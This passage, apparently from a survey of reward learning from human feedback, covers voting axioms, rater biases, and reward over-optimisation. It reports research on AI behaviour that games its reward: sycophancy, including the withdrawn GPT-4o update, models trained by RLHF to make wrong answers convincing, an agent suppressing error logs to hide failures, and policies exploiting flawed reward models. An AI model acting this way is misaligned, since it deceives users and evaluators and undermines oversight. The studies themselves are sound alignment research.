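Bradley–Terry fitting violates the second property, since the majority ranking of the five raters above was A, B, C but the fitted scores ranked the options B, A, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality if every option can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry fitting and every similar method that minimises a standard loss fail both properties. In the construction, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement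 Learning For Economics* (2026), two options have almost identical features and everyone prefers the same one. Scoring these two in the wrong order hardly affects the loss, so the comparisons between other options decide the weights and can reverse the pair's order.

Reward models with fixed features have this form, but the proof does not show how often real data cause such reversals. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that makes violations of the two properties less frequent but does not eliminate them.

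Another desirable property is that adding near-copies of an option should not change the result, as C did for B. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that achieves this by weighting comparisons differently in the Bradley–Terry loss. Nash learning is also resistant to near-copies. It corresponds to an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, and would always choose A in the example with five raters because A beats both other options. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prefer a randomised rule of this kind to picking the option that beats the most others, because several options often tie on that count.

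None of these rules solves the opening example. Nash learning would also give A every time, because A gets 55% of the votes. A voting rule can combine people's choices more fairly, but it cannot recover how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because the votes do not record that.

### Is average value the right target?

Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether a ranking should measure average value. One objection is that averaging requires comparing how much different people care, and the Bradley–Terry model bases this comparison on how consistently they choose. Suppose one person values B 1 unit above A and chooses with β = 5, while another values B only 0.2 units above A but chooses more carefully, with β = 25. Both pick B 99.3% of the time, so collecting more of their choices between A and B wouldn't show who cares more. Gölz's and Aiyer's analyses assume that β is the same for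 everyone, so a careful rater with a mild preference would count as much as a careless rater with a strong one.

Even with perfect measurements of what people value, the average may favour the wrong option. In the population that Gölz and colleagues use for their lower bound, the response with the highest average value is worth nothing to 81% of people. They call high average value necessary but not sufficient. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that giving extreme preferences more weight would help the students who need a Pell Grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Instead of maximising the average, some researchers divide raters into clusters and train the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster. This protects minorities but can let a small group block something nearly everyone else wants.

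## What raters reward besides quality

Suppose answer A is 0.3 units better than answer B, but B is longer, and every rater overvalues the longer answer by 0.5 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters then pick A only 45% of the time. A majority of 101 raters favours B 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so more than 99.9% of the time. Adding raters averages out random disagreement but not a bias they all share, so here it makes the wrong result more certain.

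Agreement between raters doesn't reveal a shared bias, because people with the same bias agree with each other. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal it either, because a reward model that has learned the bias predicts the raters' new choices better than one that hasn't.

### Length and formatting

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Ratings rose with length until the texts became repetitive. This alone does not prove a bias toward length, since a longer text may contain more useful information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) raises the same doubt about its own correction for length, because people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

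The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty per word from each score. With a penalty of 0.5 per 100 words, a 300-word answer that scored 2.0 falls to 0.5, and a 100-word answer that scored 1.4 falls to 0.9, so their order reverses. The new order is right only if the extra 200 words are padding rather than part of the answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead changes the training loss to discourage scores that depend on length, and reports better results than with a plain length penalty.

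Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. One older model did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but usually preferred the right answer when it was padded. Newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, could prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. A further adjustment to the scores reduced both biases without lowering accuracy.

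There is less evidence about formatting on its own. The *WorldPM* experiments on forum votes corrected for length and formatting together, so they do not show how much each mattered.

### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic answer is one that agrees with or flatters the user when it shouldn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred such answers in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a logistic model to predict raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was small, though, since no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage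 points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and the answers either agreed persuasively or corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though some of that preference may have been for detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so many of their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer.

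*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. A language model graded how strongly each answer in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

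| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. Among the rest, raters chose the answer that agreed more about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. They judged answers to their own prompts, whereas HH-RLHF's raters were told to choose as if they had written the requests. That could explain the difference, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

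Even when raters choose appropriately, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the dataset are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data between valid and invalid claims before training. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix, starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. The reward model then picked truthful answers somewhat more often, but it remained far from perfect.

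It is harder to measure how much training on preferences changes a model's own sycophancy. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count doesn't separate how strongly the objection affects the model from how firmly it held its first answer, and that later training stages mostly change the second. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed one component of sycophancy, excitement, positively, but not another, obsequiousness.

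### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They added hidden instructions that made language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

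| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the differences within their column could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns is much too large to be. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

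Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. Crowdworkers who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely, so a checklist may help. But it cannot help with errors that people fail to notice, and these crowdworkers missed most of the errors.

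### When raters cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators judged whether the output was correct, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for a question, during which they could read the passage, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

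The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, using three rewards. Two came from reward models for questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The third went to programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code in a pilot study.

| Reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Rise in approval |
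|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Simple program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

RLHF barely improved correctness, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on each question and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so reduced effort cannot explain it either.

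After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

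The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, since the reward imitated a shallow check. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to reward models trained on comparisons, because nobody designed that reward to be easy to fool. However, the experiment used models with only 7 billion parameters, and people judged one output at a time. They might spot more errors if they could compare two answers.

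### An agent that hides a failure

Wen's evaluators had the passage but too little time to study it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who never see part of what happened.

In one example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear there. Suppose a hidden failure is 1 point worse than a reported one, and half of all attempts succeed.

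| What happened | True value | Value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Second package installed | 11 | 11 |
| Reported failure | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | 1 | −2 |

The last two cases produce the same log, which mentions only the driver. A rater who thinks they are equally likely values that log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Trying the installation with normal error messages is worth 3.5 points on average. Suppressing the messages is worth only 3.0, but it looks like 4.5 to the rater. A reward model fitted to this rater's choices therefore favours hiding failures, even though the rater dislikes hidden failures most of all.

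A more suspicious rater would give the short log a lower value. Hiding failures no longer helps the policy once a rater who sees that log believes the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or 83%. But suspicion can also do harm. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the best choice is to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, so a policy trained on this rater's choices makes the attempt anyway and leaves the errors visible. The attempt is worth only −2.5 on average, but it shows the rater that nothing is hidden.

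Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that each situation always looks the same to the rater and that data are unlimited. When RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look the best to the rater, the chosen policy makes the rater overestimate results more than the best policy would, gives up real value to reduce underestimation, or does both. DPO has the same problem.

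Modelling what the rater believes can help. It led to the best policy in three of four tests with simulated raters, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. However, it requires knowing those beliefs, and even then some rewards remain ambiguous. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparisons cannot show whether the rater values the two differently.

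### Choices limited by attention

A rater can also have all the evidence and fail to notice the part that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of choosing A over B become

log(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = η + β × (R(A) − R(B)),

where R is the score the rater would give after considering everything relevant, β measures how much of the difference the rater detects, and η is a tendency to pick A for other reasons, such as its position or format. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair.

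A 50–50 split can now mean either that the answers are equally good or that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone notices, so that β is close to zero. The usual model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With moderately large effects, raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. If raters see each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A 53% of the time. A million votes would make the standard errors of its scores very small but would not correct their order.

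More votes help only if raters detect some of the difference. Halving β makes each vote a quarter as informative, and if β is zero, no number of votes reveals which answer is better. We also cannot estimate β, η and the true difference separately from votes alone, because votes determine only the total on the right-hand side of the formula.

Uneven attention can produce votes that no set of scores can reproduce. Xing tested 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the best-fitting scores (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win. Pooling different people and prompts could also produce it, so the result does not show that uneven attention was the cause. The test also misses the simplest biases. If raters add the same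 bonus to every confident answer, their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the bonus included in the scores.

Xing also analysed response times, using 31,854 trials in which 25 people picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at the option they already favour.

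These differences were all visible, so the experiment does not show whether response times can distinguish a real tie from an error nobody noticed. A more direct check is to plant known errors in some answers, or to have people with full information and plenty of time judge a sample of the same pairs again. If the new judgments differ from the original ones in a consistent direction, the original raters missed something.

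### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

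A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without seeing an alternative, so the rating is not a pairwise comparison, and only some users give ratings. OpenAI's account therefore links the training failure to ratings, but not to comparisons. OpenAI doesn't say what the main reward signal consisted of. If it included human comparisons, they may even have been restraining the model.

OpenAI says that before releasing an update, it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These tests suggested people liked the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It had no specific test for sycophancy and later added one. OpenAI doesn't report the side-by-side results separately, so it's unclear whether users preferred the sycophantic model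 in those comparisons. OpenAI's explanation for the sycophancy is also its own early assessment and isn't based on an experiment that removed one change at a time.

### Experts, time and AI help

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated raters would make fewer of these mistakes, but did not test this. The evaluators of programs in Wen's study were experienced Python programmers, and experience alone was not enough. Better tools may matter more, since in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments described earlier, raters with search engines and other tools improved the reward model much more than raters who saw only the conversation.

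Time matters for some tasks, since Wen's correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of people who had no time limit. But the first reward model in Wen's experiment also learned from people who judged without a time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had three minutes. The judgements behind the different rewards also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the time limit, so this is only weak evidence against giving raters more time. In Lang's example, more time with the log would not help, because the rater needs to see the error messages or check what is installed. Such checks take a lot of effort, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgements with many that take less effort.

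AI systems could do some of the checking. In the pilot study, Wen's evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while each problem in the dataset came with about 34. An AI that wrote more thorough tests would probably have exposed many of the wrong programs. Other proposals are to have an AI criticise an answer, or to have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a rater. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors.

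Replacing human raters with an AI judge can reintroduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using AI judges whose grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that de-emphasised those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

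## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

A reward model can rank most of its test pairs correctly and still be a bad training target. Test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but a policy trained on the score moves towards whatever outputs score highest. The reward model tends to overrate those outputs, and as training continues, the policy's outputs look less and less like the ones raters compared. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned score still rises but true quality falls.

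### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise a learned score is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from it.

Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Its scores put 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is similar to the held-out accuracy of many real reward models. The best of 100 responses then has an average score of 3.55 but an average true quality of only 1.77, because selection favours lucky errors as much as good responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general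 rule for normal errors. If quality and error both average zero, then

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Errors like these make the score too high, but true quality still rises with n. It can fall only if the worst errors occur among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model counts as a great strength, so the response scores 10 although its true quality is −3.

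| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality | True quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.0 | −1.05 | 2.29 |

True quality peaks when n is about 60, and at n = 1,000 selection gives worse results than taking the first response. Yet the flaw appears in only 0.2% of random pairs and lowers held-out accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, too little for most test sets to detect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model with a flaw like this, which had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

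### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response with the higher score, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

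The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain from optimisation and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers found both formulas by trying various forms on their data, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, also correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

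As the proxy reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly. With reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline and made it gentler.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold score. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

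Gao and colleagues also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method made more difference, as reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

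Independent normal errors can't produce a falling gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family of language models, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

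### More data and newer models

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. This peak followed a straight line when plotted against √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a line in M itself. A line in log M, which grows slightly faster than √log M, explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes these two formulas.

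Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. If the responses' true qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, and the best of 2M responses is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. A limit K on the KL divergence sets a second ceiling, σ√(2K). Together they give

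gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1, the ceiling set by the data is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which means raising it by about 0.7 each time the data double. However, a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones, which the theory rules out, and the experiments selected responses without training a policy.

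Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested language-model judges in creative writing. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on the choice. The gold evaluator was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Larger judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of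 about 136 Elo points, enough to win 69% of comparisons. With judges that reasoned first, larger policies peaked sooner, after about 130 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 320 for the 4-billion one. This does not necessarily conflict with Gao's finding that two policies peaked at the same KL divergence, because training steps and KL divergence measure different things.

### High accuracy from the wrong features

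A reward model can predict preferences well by relying on features that only happen to accompany good behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where such a model predicts held-out preferences accurately but produces a poor policy. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 preference pairs per task, labelled according to a known true reward.

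| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training clips for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a short distance between them. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past, so the policy brought the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

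Poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures, because the policies earned high learned rewards. In the feeding task, the reward model assigned 277 points to the faulty policy and only 124 to a policy trained on the true reward.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant input. The scratching robot kept failing even with more data, a larger reward model and no irrelevant inputs. It improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a direct signal that the robot had scratched the itch. These reward models were small networks, and large pretrained ones may learn concepts like scratching more easily.

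### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the policy

Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which also affect the trained policy. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the average for the policy's responses, and the effect grows with the gap. If all the responses a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, training hardly changes it, even if the scores rank them perfectly.

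Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes the minimum time ten times as long. The same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's badly, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

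To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of an existing reward model as the true reward. They made one perfectly accurate reward by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on ordinary reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses.

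After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset had a correlation of −0.51 with that gain, partly because of the deliberately unhelpful reward. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

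The gaps don't matter for best-of-n selection, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always ideal for it. Benchmark results reflect this difference. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model. An earlier study, *Rethinking Reward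 Model Evaluation* (2024), also found that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection better than those of reinforcement learning.

Two judges with similar benchmark scores can have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes training the same policy with each of two such judges. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

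In Raychev's experiments, more accurate judges usually led to worse policies. Judges that reasoned first matched the gold evaluator's choices on fixed pairs of stories more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge was also more useful partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, than later, at 82.3%.

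These results depend heavily on the gold evaluator, which also answered directly and may have shared the direct judges' preferences. A different language model chose the stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them. Policies could also earn high gold ratings despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

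### How well the defences work

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but there is little evidence that it makes the policy move in a better direction. In Gao's experiments, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty raised the proxy score and otherwise acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the KL divergence from the learned reward, and their robot performed even worse because the policy exploited errors in the estimate.

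A strong penalty also prevents real gains when the reward model is still useful. In one of Raychev's tests, the policy's peak gold rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. That test was short, and a stronger penalty might have done better in a longer one.

Stopping training early can prevent a large drop in quality. One of Raychev's policies peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Most losses were smaller, averaging 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with direct ones. It is hard to know when to stop, because the learned score may still be rising while the gold rating falls. Developers need some other measure, such as new human comparisons of the policy's outputs.

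Ensembles combine several reward models, either by averaging their scores or by relying on the lower ones. They work if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose one of five reward models gives the flawed response a score of 10 and the other four correctly give it −3. Its average score is −0.4, so best-of-n selection will almost never choose it from a large set. If all five models make the same mistake and give it 10, its average score is still 10.

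The experiments fit this reasoning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation in a version of Gao's setup. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that such methods help most when the labels are noisy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, and worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even ensembles with separately pretrained members failed to stop some kinds of exploitation, because every member made similar errors.

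Fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs deal with the cause more directly. The endless *Pong* rallies described earlier occurred without them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The final gold score should rise by

βd log k,

so three rounds would bring almost half the benefit of ten. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

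*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the decrease began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

New data did not fix the behaviour of Tien and colleagues' robot. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers compared ten new clips from the latest policy with one another and with the old clips, then continued training the same reward model. The model still predicted held-out preferences very well, but optimising it produced a poor policy. Tien and colleagues call this test preliminary, and a reward model trained from scratch each round might have done better.

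In all these simulations, the new labels were based on which output was actually better. Human raters may not know this, so their comparisons can correct only the errors they notice.
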